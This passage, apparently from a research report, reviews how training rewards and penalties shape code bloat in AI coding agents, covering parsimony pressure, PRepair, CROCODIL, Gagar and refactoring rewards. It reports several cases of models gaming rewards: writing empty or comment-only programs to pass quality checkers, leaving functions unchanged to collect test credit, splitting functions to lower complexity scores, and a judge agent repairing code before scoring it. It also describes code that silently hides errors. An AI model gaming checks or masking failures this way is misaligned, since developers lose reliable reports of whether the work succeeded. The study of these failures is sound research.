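Both runs should include the ban on error masking, so that only the size limit differs. When the limit rejects a change, the agent gets a second look at its code, which may improve the code regardless of the limit. To account for this, the team can ask the agent in the run without a limit to review its change once before finishing. Tasks the agent gives up on must stay in the results, or a limit that blocks difficult repairs will look harmless.

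After each run, the team should inject faults to expose silent fallbacks, where the program carries on with a wrong or invented value and reports nothing. A script can disconnect the database, remove a required setting, supply a malformed record or make an outside service return an error. The faults should affect the code that the task changed. For each fault, the team decides beforehand what the program should do, since a retry may be right for a dropped connection but wrong for a missing setting.

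The team would then compare hidden tests passed, silent fallbacks, total lines and total decisions. A useful limit would reduce lines and decisions without increasing silent fallbacks or failed tests.

A hundred pairs can reveal only fairly large differences in the pass rate. For small differences, the 95% interval extends on each side by about

1.96 × √(share of pairs with different outcomes ÷ number of pairs)

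Pan and colleagues had 1,996 pairs, and their interval for the new task alone was about ±1.5 percentage points, which implies that the two outcomes differed in roughly 13% of pairs. With 100 pairs and the same share, the interval would be about ±7 points (1.96 × √(0.13 ÷ 100)).

This is a rough guide, because Pan and colleagues' 1,996 pairs came from running 200 tasks with ten combinations of coding system and model. On their stricter measure, which also required earlier tests to pass, outcomes differed in 21% of pairs. At that rate, 100 pairs would give a margin of error of about ±9 percentage points.

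If the team finds no difference in the pass rate, the limit could therefore still be lowering the rate by five points. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would take more than 500 pairs. A large effect on silent fallbacks would be easier to see. If 20 tasks had a silent fallback only with the limit and 5 had one only without it, the difference would be 15 points, with an interval from about 6 to 24. An increase that large would be a good reason to drop the limit, even if the code was shorter and every visible test passed.

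## Penalising large edits and complexity in training

A size limit can make an agent shorten its code, but it doesn't change the underlying model, which will probably write the next change just as long. A developer who trains the model can try to change this tendency with a complexity penalty, which reduces the training reward based on code size, edit length or complexity.

The idea is older than language models. In genetic programming, a computer keeps a population of programs, scores each one on a set of tests, and breeds the next generation from the higher-scoring ones. These programs also become bloated. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) quotes the field's definition of bloat as "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness", where fitness is a program's score.

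### How selection on test scores makes programs grow

Suppose a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness. Suppose also that breeding leaves the average length unchanged, as it does when two parents swap pieces and one gains what the other loses. Selection is then the only thing that can change the average length, and the expected change per generation is

mean size change = Cov(length, fitness) ÷ mean fitness

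Cov stands for covariance. Each program's length minus the average length is multiplied by its fitness minus the average fitness, and the covariance is the average of these products. It is positive when longer programs tend to score better.

Take a population of four programs:

| Program | Length | Fitness | Fitness − 0.08 × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 3.2 |
| B | 20 | 6 | 4.4 |
| C | 30 | 5 | 2.6 |
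| D | 40 | 7 | 3.8 |

The average length is 25 and the average fitness is 5.5. The covariance is (22.5 − 2.5 − 2.5 + 22.5) ÷ 4 = 10, so the expected growth is 10 ÷ 5.5, or 1.8 per generation. The programs grow because the longest happens to be the fittest and the shortest the least fit, even though length is not part of the score.

The equation fits a 1994 experiment cited in *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024), in which growth was proportional to the strength of selection and bloat disappeared when the experimenter ignored fitness. The same paper gives two reasons why long programs do well. First, any given behaviour has many more long versions than short ones, so a search is more likely to find a long one. Second, breeding usually damages a program, so code that does nothing is useful because damage to it is harmless.

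### The penalty that stops the growth

The usual remedy, which *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) describes, is parsimony pressure. It replaces fitness with

penalised fitness = fitness − c × length

Growth stops when penalised fitness has no covariance with length. Subtracting c × length lowers the covariance by c × Var(length), where Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The right value is therefore

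c = Cov(length, fitness) ÷ Var(length)

The variance of the four lengths is 125, so c is 10 ÷ 125, or 0.08. In the last column of the table, program B overtakes D, which was the fittest. The expected average length stays at 25. But if fitness is the number of tests passed, the search now ranks a program that passes six tests above one that passes seven.

This value of c is right only for these four programs. According to the survey, a constant c only partly controls size, and a later method recalculates c during the run.

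Another option is to use length only to break ties between equally fit programs, so that a less fit program never beats a fitter one. This can still do harm. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018) constructs a problem in which fitness rises only after a program has gained several new pieces, each useless alone. A search without the tie-break can collect these pieces by chance, but the tie-break keeps discarding them because they add length before they improve fitness.

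### What carries over to language models

The earlier model of guards and repairs follows the growth equation because each round of training made the agent use each approach in proportion to that approach's share of the successes. If longer solutions pass more often, their share rises and so does the average length.

Something similar happens in real training. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair short programs, rewarding only correctness. As training went on, the models repaired more programs correctly, but their edits also grew, until the changed lines exceeded 60% of the original program's length. Goedecke guessed that pass-only rewards make code changes larger, and this result is more direct evidence that they do, though Ke and colleagues didn't count how many of the extra lines were guards.

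The analogy fails in several ways. Training adjusts a single model instead of breeding programs, so solutions aren't cut apart and don't need padding to protect them. A language model's extra code consists of recognisable habits, such as validating inputs, that carry over from one task to others. The model can also write a repair with five necessary parts in one attempt, without relying on chance to assemble them. A developer therefore can't use the formula to compute c for a language model. As the analogy warns, though, answers will get longer if longer ones earn more reward, even if nobody wants them to.

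### Why the penalty should apply only to passing code

Suppose a passing solution earns 1, a failing one earns 0, and an agent can submit nothing and earn 0. The agent has a chance p of solving the task, and any edit costs 0.2. If the penalty applies to every edit,

expected reward for trying = p − 0.2

This is negative whenever p is below 20%, so the agent does better to leave such tasks undone. If the penalty is gated, meaning that it applies only when the solution passes,

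expected reward for trying = p × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8p

With the gate, the expected reward is positive for any success probability p above zero, so trying is always worthwhile. At a 10% chance of success, the expected reward is −0.10 without the gate and +0.08 with it. An ungated penalty therefore discourages a model from attempting hard tasks, which are the ones it has most to learn from.

GRPO makes this worse because it scores each attempt relative to others on the same task. When every attempt in a group fails, an ungated penalty is the only difference between their scores, so training favours the shortest failure. With a 5% success rate, all eight attempts in a group would fail 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and those groups would reward only brevity. With a gated penalty, all eight failures earn 0, so the group has no effect on training.

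The size of the penalty matters as well. One experiment in *MONA* (2025), a study of reward hacking, combined a test score between 0 and 1 with a penalty of 0.002 per character, or between 0.2 and 1.0 for typical answers. If the penalty is simply subtracted from the test score, a 500-character solution that passes every test scores 0, the same as a blank answer that fails them all. *Planning with Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2023) used a safer reward, the share of tests passed plus a bonus of at most 0.1 for short code. In the paper's example, a solution shrank from 187 characters to 78 and still passed.

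### Empty programs with perfect quality scores

In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe REAL, a method that uses automatic checkers to find security holes and maintainability problems such as missing type annotations and unreachable code. In early experiments, they rewarded a model only for passing the checkers, not for producing working code. The model learnt to write empty programs or nothing but comments, which passed because they contained no defects to find.

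In later experiments, after quality-only training, the smallest model's code passed the maintainability check on 99.8% of a set of programming problems but solved only 4.4% of them, down from 19.7% before training. The share solved by the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, fell only from 59.0% to 56.5%, so this training doesn't always cause a large drop in a capable model.

Rewarding only the tests also made the code less secure. Before this training, 88% of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs for database tasks were free of the security holes the checker looked for. Afterwards, only 6% were. Training on the average of the test and security rewards worked much better. The model solved 86% of the tasks, and all its code passed the security check.

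REAL averages its rewards without a gate, so a clean program that fails every test still earns the quality half. REAL still worked, probably because solving the task adds to the reward and code that won't run incurs a penalty of 1. But its checkers detected particular defects rather than excess code, so the result doesn't show that a penalty on size would be equally safe without a gate.

The gate also has to test behaviour. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) awards a code checker's score only to grammatically valid programs. That makes the checker's output reliable, but a file containing only comments would also pass. Kadam also found across the literature that training on a single automated quality signal invites gaming, including policies that emit trivial code.

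### BoostAPR's capped penalty

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BOOSTAPR*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to repair bugs in whole repositories. The model writes four candidate patches for each bug, and a harness tries to apply each patch and runs the tests. Each patch then gets a score:

score = credit for applying cleanly + credit for the share of tests passed − weight × min(rate × patch size, cap)

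Suppose the weight is 1, the rate is 0.01 per line and the cap is 0.2. A 5-line patch loses 0.05, while a 20-line patch and a 200-line patch both lose 0.2. The cap limits the penalty for necessary long repairs, but it also means that bloat beyond 20 lines adds no further penalty.

A smaller language model learns to predict the score from the patch alone, and reinforcement learning uses its predictions, rather than the score itself, as the reward. Hiding the bug report from this model raised the success rate from 38.9% to 40.7%. But whether a new guard is warranted usually depends on code outside the patch, so a model given only the patch is unlikely to distinguish needless guards from necessary ones.

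The penalty applies to failing patches as well as passing ones. An agent can't avoid it by giving up, because output that isn't a patch receives a further penalty of 1.5. For a bug it can't solve, its best option is probably a tiny patch that applies cleanly and doesn't break any passing tests.

Another model distributes the reward over the changed lines. In its training data, every edited line of a passing patch is labelled good, even a pointless guard. Karpathy described the same problem with rewarding every step of a successful attempt.

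The trained model fixed 40.7% of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real GitHub issues, up from 17.8%. Li and colleagues tested many parts of the method separately, but not the size penalty, and they don't report whether patches became shorter. So correctness can improve greatly in training that includes a capped size penalty, but BoostAPR provides no evidence that the penalty reduces bloat.

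### PRepair's comparison between working repairs

Ke and colleagues do measure edit size. Their method, PRepair, has the model plant bugs in working programs and then learn to repair them. For each buggy program, it writes eight repairs, and the rewards are

- 0 for a repair that fails
- 1 for a repair that passes, if too few of the eight pass
- 1 − β × s for a repair that passes, if enough of them pass

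The value of s lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how large the repair's edit is compared with those of the other passing repairs. It is 0.5 for an edit of average size, 0.73 for one a standard deviation above average, and 0.27 for one a standard deviation below. The best settings for the larger model on Python were β = 0.05 and a threshold of 80% passing. With these settings, even the working repair with the largest edit scores more than 0.95, so it always scores higher than a failed repair.

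A difference of a few hundredths in reward can matter because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. Suppose all eight repairs pass, four with short edits and four with long ones. They earn 0.987 and 0.963, which rescale to +1 and −1, so edit size alone determines the training signal. If one of the long repairs fails instead, the rescaled values are about +0.41 for short repairs, +0.34 for long ones and −2.64 for the failure. Correctness therefore dominates until the model can reliably solve the task, after which edit size dominates. Like the later form of parsimony pressure, the penalty adapts to the current set of programs, and it needs no reference solution.

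The results for a 7-billion-parameter model, in Python and in the hardware language Verilog, were:

| Training | Python, passes | Python, passes with a minimal edit | Verilog, passes | Verilog, passes with a minimal edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| PRepair | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

A repair counts as minimal here if it changes no more lines than the reference repair. Training only for correctness made minimal repairs rarer in both languages. Adding the penalty for large edits made them more common than before training, without reducing correctness. The Verilog result may overstate the benefit, since the training and test programs came from the same dataset.

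The strength of the penalty seems to matter more than the threshold. When Ke and colleagues removed the threshold and penalised every passing repair, the Python results barely changed (90.7% and 81.7%). Raising the penalty strength, β, to 0.25 lowered them to 88.8% and 77.9%.

The penalty may also have narrowed the range of repairs that the smaller, 3-billion-parameter model tried. With ten attempts at each Python bug, the untrained model solved 86.5% and the penalised one 81.1%, although the penalised model was far better on a single attempt. The larger model showed almost no such loss.

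Penalising edit size and penalising length can favour different repairs. In one PRepair example, a function that rounds numbers to the nearest integer rounded halves in the wrong direction. PRepair's model swapped two lines and changed nothing else. The model trained on correctness alone replaced the function with one about half as long, which rounded negative halves wrongly and no longer handled empty input. A penalty on total length would have favoured this rewrite, whereas a penalty on edit size favours the two-line swap, which kept the handling of empty input.

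### CROCODIL's reward for doing nothing

A codebase often contains code by several models, and Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, suspected that each model rewrites the others' code in its own style. They had five models reimplement functions from Rust projects and then apply real changes to their own and one another's versions. In 14 of 16 pairings, the four open-weight models made smaller edits to their own code than to another model's, though only seven of the differences were statistically significant.

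Their remedy is a reward with two factors:

reward = size factor × test factor

size factor = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.33 × Dₘ ÷ Dₕ)

D is (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1). Dₘ is its value for the model's edit, and Dₕ is its value for the edit in the original pull request. The test factor gives 0.2 if the code builds, up to 0.4 for passing tests that the old function already passed, and up to 0.4 for passing tests of the new behaviour.

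Multiplying the factors works partly as a gate, because small code that doesn't build earns nothing. But the old function already builds and passes its old tests, so the model can collect most of the test factor without doing the task:

| Output | Size factor | Test factor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete change, same size as the original programmer's | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Complete change, twice as many characters and lines | 0.43 | 1.0 | 0.43 |
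| No change, and the function still builds | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Code that doesn't build | any | 0 | 0 |

A fully working change with about 40% more characters and lines than the programmer's earns no more reward than leaving the function alone. Even an attempt of the ideal size earns more on average than leaving the function alone only if it succeeds at least 80% of the time, assuming that failed attempts don't build. If failed attempts build and pass the old tests, the required success rate is about 50%. Before training, the model that Zhong and colleagues used, Olmo3 7B, solved only 12% to 24% of the tasks.

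After training, the model returned the function unchanged in 19.94% of cases. All of these were failures, since Zhong and colleagues had discarded tasks that the old function already solved. Leaving the function unchanged earned less reward in practice than the table suggests, because at most 37% of the unchanged functions built. The others probably failed to build because the rest of the pull request had changed the code around them. The trained model also skipped small but necessary edits. For example, when a change renamed an error type, the model kept the old name.

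Training still helped overall. On functions written by Qwen3.5, the average edit fell from 0.54 to 0.20, on a scale from the smallest edit any model made on the task to the largest. A fairer comparison covers only tasks that the model solved both before and after training, which leaves out the unchanged functions. On those tasks, the average edit fell less, from 0.31 to 0.22. The share of tasks solved rose from 16.9% to 19.1%. It also rose for three of the other four sources of code, and fell only for code the model had written itself.

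A simple fix would be to give credit for the old tests only when at least one new test passes. Doing nothing would then earn at most 0.2.

### Learning to make minimal repairs

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan knew the smallest repair for each of their 400 buggy programs, and half of those repairs change a single token, such as `<` to `<=`. They could therefore measure excess directly:

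excess edit distance = share of tokens the model changed − share the minimal repair changes

If a function has 100 tokens and the minimal repair changes one, a model that changes 20 has an excess of 0.19. The frontier models tested averaged 0.195. The instruction to preserve the original code lowered the average to 0.131 and reduced added cognitive complexity by 26.6%. Excess fell in all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. But GPT-5.5 with the instruction (0.157) had more than twice the excess of Claude Opus 4.7 without it (0.070), so an operator may gain more from changing the model than from changing the prompt.

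The study also has some of the best evidence that oversized changes are defensive. Among the 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5, 64.2% added broad validation, checks or fallbacks, and 63.2% rewrote how data flowed through the function. GPT-5.5 assigned these labels, and five models, including GPT-5.5, largely agreed on the defensive ones. But these repairs were the worst 6% of those that passed, and excluding GPT-5.5's own repairs lowers the defensive share to 53%.

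Zhu, Lim and Kan then tried to train the habit away in a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B. They trained it on 4,141 programs with planted bugs, then tested it on the same types of bug and on 20 new types:

| Training method | Passes, familiar bug types | Passes, new bug types | Excess, new bug types | General coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the minimal repair | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
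| Imitate its own smallest working repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Prefer its smallest working repair to its largest | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Fine-tuning on the minimal repairs halved the model's general coding score, which was 32.6% before training. It taught the model something close to a list of known bugs to reverse, which didn't help with other bugs. In reinforcement learning, the model tries its own repairs and gets a higher reward when a working repair is small, so it learns a preference for small repairs that applies to every bug.

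That explanation fits the rest of the table. Performance on new bugs didn't collapse when the model was fine-tuned on its own successful repairs, so the problem seems to come from copying answers from elsewhere rather than from fine-tuning itself. Reinforcement learning also had nearly its full effect when it could adjust only a small add-on to the model. Zhu, Lim and Kan take this as a sign that minimal editing is mostly a matter of style, which the model can adopt without learning a new skill.

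Their reward is −0.2 for a failure and 0.1 minus the excess for a pass. The penalty for excess is gated, so it applies only to passes, but it has no cap. A passing repair with an excess of 0.4 gets −0.3, which is worse than failing. This did no visible harm here because every bug had a repair of one or two lines. Some real bugs need long repairs that nobody knows in advance, and for those the same reward could teach a model that failing is better than fixing the bug.

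Penalising complexity worked badly in one experiment on one small model. When Zhu, Lim and Kan added cognitive complexity to the reward, the trained model's repairs added 0.77 points of complexity on average, compared with 0.68 after training on correctness alone and 0.19 with the ordinary reward. They suspect that the measure is too coarse for such small repairs. Most one-line repairs leave complexity unchanged, so a good edit and a slightly bloated one often get the same score. The penalty might work better on longer code.

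### From short functions to codebases that last

The training's effect on edit size carried over to real bugs, at least to small ones. On Java bugs that each lay within a single function, training a 14-billion-parameter model in the same way reduced the average number of tokens it changed from 40.3 to 34.5, and the pass rate barely moved (14.9% before, 14.5% after). This is encouraging because the model had trained only on planted Python bugs, but it solved few of the real ones.

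None of these experiments tested whether a codebase stays smaller or easier to change after many tasks. PRepair, CROCODIL and *When Models Edit Too Much* all train on single functions. BoostAPR works on whole repositories, but one bug at a time.

Penalising large edits during training could reduce some bloat. The agent that built SlopCodeBench's circuit simulator copied its number-reading function when it could have added a switch to the original. Copying was the larger edit, so a penalty on edit size would have discouraged it. The penalty would also have discouraged the 60 lines GPT-5.4 added to fix a one-line bug.

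A penalty on large edits also penalises cleanup. Merging two copies of a date parser might delete 60 lines and change 20 calls, and the penalty would count all 80 lines against the agent. In the earlier model of accumulating guards, adding 0.5 guards per session and removing 10% of existing ones led to a total of 5. If a penalty halved both rates, the guards would accumulate more slowly but still reach 0.25 ÷ 0.05 = 5. If it discouraged removal more than addition, the codebase would end up with more guards than it would without the penalty.

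A developer could penalise net lines added instead, so that deletions reduce the penalty. That would reward merging the parsers, but it would also have rewarded the shorter rewrite of the rounding function, which lacked a check for empty input, if that rewrite had passed the tests.

The smallest edit isn't always the best for later tasks. The narrow `xrange` repair in SWE-maintain's scheduling library was small and passed its tests, but it later broke an unrelated task. A reward that ends with the current task can't account for later failures. A gate that relies on weak tests can't either, because a short handler that hides an error passes those tests and incurs only a small size penalty.

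New features are harder still because they have no minimal repair. CROCODIL uses the size of the original programmer's edit, which is available only for work that somebody has already done. PRepair avoids this problem by comparing working attempts with each other. Its reward is probably the easiest of these to extend to larger tasks, though it requires several working attempts at each one.

A fairly simple experiment, still missing, would test whether the results on small repairs carry over to longer work. A developer could train two copies of a model, one with a small, gated penalty and one without, and have both extend the same programs through dozens of tasks. Hidden tests at each step should include failures such as a lost database connection. The results carry over if the penalised model's programs end up shorter than the other model's, pass as many tests and hide no more errors.

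## Rewarding refactoring and choosing among working solutions

A penalty on size or edit length can favour a three-line handler that hides an error over a longer repair. Developers can avoid this by comparing the solutions that pass and rewarding the better ones more. They can also reward an agent for cleaning up code that already works.

An ordinary pass-or-fail reward doesn't encourage refactoring or favor one working solution over another. *The Verification Horizon* notes in its closing discussion that working bug fixes range from root-cause repairs to workarounds that only suppress the symptoms. These all pass, so they earn the same reward.

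GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, compares attempts at the same task, but it can't distinguish between attempts that earn the same reward. Suppose three of four attempts pass, so the average reward is 0.75. In a common version of GRPO, each attempt's credit is its reward minus that average, so each pass gets +0.25 and the failure gets −0.75. Credit determines how strongly training encourages or discourages what the model did, so training encourages the neatest pass and the messiest one equally.

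### How Gagar shifts credit between working solutions

Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, describe a method called Gagar that breaks this tie. The model makes 16 attempts at a task, and the method keeps the task only if some attempts pass and others fail. A second AI agent then compares all the attempts. It can read the repository, run its own checks and review how each solution was developed.

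The grader scores each passing solution from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Examples of what lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable approach | 30% | Working around a symptom |
| Precision | 25% | Scattered special cases, redundant fallbacks |
| Minimal changes | 20% | Redundant helpers, unrelated refactoring |
| No side effects | 15% | Changes to unrelated behaviour |
| Consistency with the codebase | 10% | New mechanisms where existing ones would do |

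These criteria cover most of the complaints about agents' code, including needless fallbacks and duplicated helpers. The scores place each solution in one of three tiers, and its tier and rank determine a quality factor. The best solution in the top tier gets a factor of 1 and the others in that tier get 0.9. Solutions in the middle tier get between 0.85 and 0.4, and those in the bottom tier get 0.2. Gagar then calculates

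new credit = old credit × quality factor ÷ average quality factor of the passing solutions

Take the shop whose import crashes on the German price "19,99", and suppose the tests check only that the import finishes. Four attempts might receive the following credit:

| Attempt | Result | Quality factor | Old credit | New credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each supplier's number format | Pass | 1 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
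| Does the same, with a redundant helper | Pass | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Catches the error and sets the price to 0 | Pass | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Still crashes | Fail | none | −0.75 | −0.75 |

The average quality factor is 0.683, so the best solution's credit rises to 0.25 × 1 ÷ 0.683, or 0.37. The three passing solutions still receive 0.75 in total, but the handler that gives stock away now gets a fifth as much credit as the proper repair.

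Gagar caps the multiplier it uses to restore total credit at 1.5. If only two of the four attempts passed, with factors of 1 and 0.2, fully restoring the total would take a multiplier of 1.67, so the cap would reduce the total positive credit from 1 to 0.95.

### Why the total has to stay the same

A simpler method would lower the credit of poor solutions and change nothing else. In the example, the credit for the passes would then total only 0.51, while the failure would still have −0.75. Training would discourage failed attempts more than it encouraged successful ones.

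Dong and colleagues tried this, and training became unstable. Over 30 training steps, the average attempt grew from 47,100 tokens to 114,100, compared with 69,900 under full Gagar. The success rate on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, fell from 56.5% to 48.8% within two steps and recovered only partly.

### Gagar's results

In the main experiment, Dong and colleagues trained MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a model with 310 billion parameters, with and without Gagar. They stopped the run without Gagar at step 28 because its DeepSWE success rate had dropped from 58.5% to 50.2%. The Gagar run was at 62.2% by then and later peaked at 63.4%. Much of the 12-point gap at step 28 therefore comes from the other run's decline, and the difference between 63.4% and 58.5% is probably a better measure of the benefit. On SWE-bench Pro, Gagar reached 62.5%, while the ordinary run levelled off at about 59%.

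Claude Opus 5 ranked solutions to 30 DeepSWE tasks for code quality, without being told which model had produced them. It gave Gagar's solutions an average of 4.03 out of 5, against 3.70 for the others. Among solutions that passed, Gagar's had an average win rate of 69.8%.

This is encouraging, but Opus 5 used the same five criteria as the training grader, so the result mostly shows that the model learnt to satisfy those criteria. Dong and colleagues don't report whether the code was shorter or hid fewer errors, and they didn't test whether it was easier to extend.

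The earlier model of guards and repairs suggests that even a fairly poor grader could help. In that model, guards passed 85% of the time and repairs 70%. If the reward is multiplied by 0.2 for each guard the grader recognises and left unchanged otherwise, repair becomes the better strategy once the grader recognises only about 22% of passing guards.

However, Gagar can favour a repair only if at least one of the attempts contains one that works. A single passing attempt keeps its full credit even if it is a workaround, and so do passing solutions that are all equally bad. If a model already writes guards 87% of the time, about a fifth of its 16-attempt groups would contain no passing repair. The method is weakest on hard bugs, where repairs seldom pass and a better signal would be most useful.

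Claude Opus 5 took about 2,000 seconds to grade each group of attempts, and the specially trained grader that replaced it took about 600.

### Paying an agent to refactor

Gagar doesn't encourage clean-up, since unrelated refactoring lowers a solution's score. That is sensible for a bug fix, but it means nobody gets rewarded for merging two date parsers that earlier tasks left behind. For that, refactoring has to be the task. A simple reward would be

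reward = a × branches removed + b × duplicated lines removed, if every test that passed before still passes

reward = 0 otherwise

where a and b set the value of each improvement. Merging the parsers would earn credit for the copied lines and for the decisions inside the deleted copy.

Kadam tested a related reward on two of Google's Gemma 4 models. The models earned it for programs that passed their tests and in which code analysers found no problems, so it rewarded writing clean new code rather than cleaning up old code. For the larger model, maintainability problems in the best of four attempts fell from 19.2 to 12.9 per thousand lines after training. Cognitive complexity and the score from a language model judge hardly changed.

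The effect on correctness depended on the test. On HumanEval+, an older set of short problems, the larger model's success rate was 88.3% after training, compared with 96.1% for a single attempt before training. On problems from programming contests held after the model's training data ended, the success rate did not clearly change. Kadam suspects that the model may have seen the older problems before, or that its score was already so close to perfect that it could only fall.

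The side effects of such rewards are mostly unknown. Of the 124 training studies in Kadam's review, only 15 measured any aspect of quality besides the one the training was meant to improve.

### Whether refactored code still behaves the same

A refactoring reward is only as reliable as its check that the code's behaviour hasn't changed. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) tested how well ordinary test suites catch such changes. They asked six models to simplify or speed up short Python programs that came with tests. Then they ran each original and its new version on 1,000 to 2,000 automatically generated inputs and compared the outputs, a method called differential fuzzing. Any difference counted as a change in behaviour.

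Excluding programs that crashed on compilation or ran too long left 3,538 refactorings. Between 19% and 35% of them changed the program's behaviour, depending on the model. The rate was about 26% both for simplifying code and for speeding it up, even though the models had instructions to return the original if they couldn't change it safely.

The existing tests missed 202 of the 933 faulty refactorings, or about 22%. If every equivalent refactoring passed its tests, about one in 14 of all the refactorings that passed had changed the program's behaviour. More tests didn't necessarily help. The tests in the dataset with 21 per problem missed slightly more of the faulty refactorings than those in the dataset with three, perhaps because many of the 21 exercised the same paths.

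The models in this study are old, and none worked as an agent that could run tests and correct itself. The newest well-known ones are Qwen-2.5, GPT-4o and Olmo-3. Current agents probably do better on programs this small, but they also work on much larger codebases, and the error rate was highest for the longest programs.

In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) gave 230 pieces of Java code to a newer model, GPT-5.1, with the prompt "Refactor this code for improved readability", then fed each result back to the model, for five rounds in all. The average piece grew from 56 lines to about 73, and from 3.1 methods (Java's functions) to about 6. Most of the changes came in the first two rounds. By the fifth, the model left roughly 90% of the lines unchanged, but it never stopped editing altogether.

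The share of unit tests passed fell by less than one percentage point per round. When refactoring broke something, it was usually an edge case such as empty input. Refactoring may have changed behaviour more often than these results show, because Peitek and colleagues relied on existing tests, and such tests missed a fifth of the faulty versions in Dristi and Dwyer's study.

This kind of refactoring also conflicts with a size budget. The model made the code about 30% longer while trying to make it more readable, mostly by dividing it into smaller methods. Nobody asked people whether they found the result easier to read.

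Strict equivalence also has a drawback, because it preserves code that hides errors. A perfect equivalence check would reject a version of the price lookup that reports a database failure instead of returning 0. A refactoring reward can therefore encourage merging duplicates and deleting checks that never fail, but not removing handlers that hide errors. Developers have to treat removing those handlers as a bug fix, with a new test that expects the error.

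### Ways to game a refactoring reward

An agent can often improve a complexity score just by moving code around. The agents that Chapados and colleagues tested did this by splitting functions. Counting branches across the whole program removes most of the benefit of moving code, but an agent could still lower the count by replacing a chain of `if` statements with a lookup table, whether or not the table is easier to follow.

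A reward for removing mess can encourage an agent to make it. Suppose the reward is 0.01 for each duplicated line removed. An agent that adds a feature with 40 copied lines and then merges them earns 0.4, while an agent that writes a single shared function from the start earns nothing. Comparing the code from before and after the whole session solves this, because the copied lines cancel out. In training on long chains of tasks, the comparison has to cover the whole chain, or the agent could earn reward by leaving a mess in one task and cleaning it up in the next.

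Thin tests also let an agent earn the reward by deleting code that the program needs. Deleting the check for a missing item from the corrected price lookup removes two lines and one decision. If no test looks up a missing item, the agent is rewarded even though the shop has lost its error message. Differential fuzzing would catch this if it generated an item number that doesn't exist. *DIFUZZI* (2026) is a recent tool for this kind of comparison. Fuzzing is harder to apply to code that depends on a database or the network, because someone must also simulate the failures.

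Replacing the metrics with a judge brings different problems. When the Qwen Team trained a model to build web pages, judges that looked only at source code and screenshots scored longer code higher, and the model learnt to write more and more of it. With a judge that operated the finished page in a browser, output length stayed stable and the model scored better on test tasks.

Judges that can run code still make mistakes. *The Verification Horizon* describes an agent that evaluated whole generated codebases but sometimes repaired the code before scoring it, or explained away failing tests. With better instructions, the strongest judge model picked the candidate with the highest test score, out of up to four, 70.4% of the time. Judging tidiness may be harder, since no test suite can check the answer.

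Judges also vary in how well they agree with people. Kadam cites a study in which a model's readability scores for Python had almost no correlation (0.02) with human ratings. Kadam's own judge, which corrected for length, had a correlation of 0.79 with Kadam's ratings of the same code. A developer should therefore check a judge against human ratings before using it as a reward, and again during training, when the model may have learned the judge's weaknesses.

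Repeated rewards can also produce pointless work. When Peitek and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to focus on meaningful names, it renamed things in every round, affecting about 20% of lines on average even when the original code was well written. An agent rewarded for each round of "better" names would have an incentive to keep renaming.

### Comparing remedies at equal cost

Many remedies, such as a reviewer agent or a round of self-criticism, give the model more chances to get the code right. The code might improve just as much if the operator used the extra model calls for fresh attempts and kept the best one.

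Kadam tested this with four models. In the baseline, called best-of-n, the model writes n independent solutions. A script discards those that fail the examples in the task description and ranks the rest by the number and severity of the problems analysers find. Each competing technique could use the same number of calls. Techniques that needed only one call, such as a prompt asking for quality, used the rest for extra attempts, which were ranked the same way.

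The results for the larger Gemma 4 model, with up to four calls per task, show why the choice of measure matters:

| Technique | Analyser's problems per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity per function | Judge's score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary attempt | 26.5 | 9.83 | 3.74 |
| Quality instruction | 24.7 | 8.94 | 4.03 |
| Plan first | 23.6 | 8.96 | 4.03 |
| Self-refinement | 24.6 | 9.15 | 4.21 |
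| Analyser feedback loop | 10.2 | 9.01 | 3.94 |
| Best of four attempts | 19.2 | 8.86 | 4.48 |

Choosing the best of four attempts left fewer problems and got higher scores from the judge than the quality instruction, planning or self-refinement, though every technique looks useful compared with a single attempt. The differences in complexity between the four-call techniques are too small to mean much.

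The analyser flagged by far the fewest problems in code from the feedback loop, which sends the analyser's findings back to the model for correction. But the judge preferred code chosen as the best of four attempts. During the session, the model in the feedback loop had learnt what the analyser flagged and removed it, without making the code better by the other measures.

Kadam compared the techniques on four measures that the ranking didn't use: cognitive complexity, the judge's score and two security benchmarks that run the code. Testing four models gave 16 comparisons per technique. Best-of-four matched or beat prompting, planning, self-refinement, a reviewer agent and retrieval of examples in 13 to 16 of them, depending on the technique. Many of these were ties within the margin of error, and human raters found no clear difference between best-of-four and any other technique. The results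 suggest that the elaborate techniques add little, but they are weaker evidence that sampling is much better.

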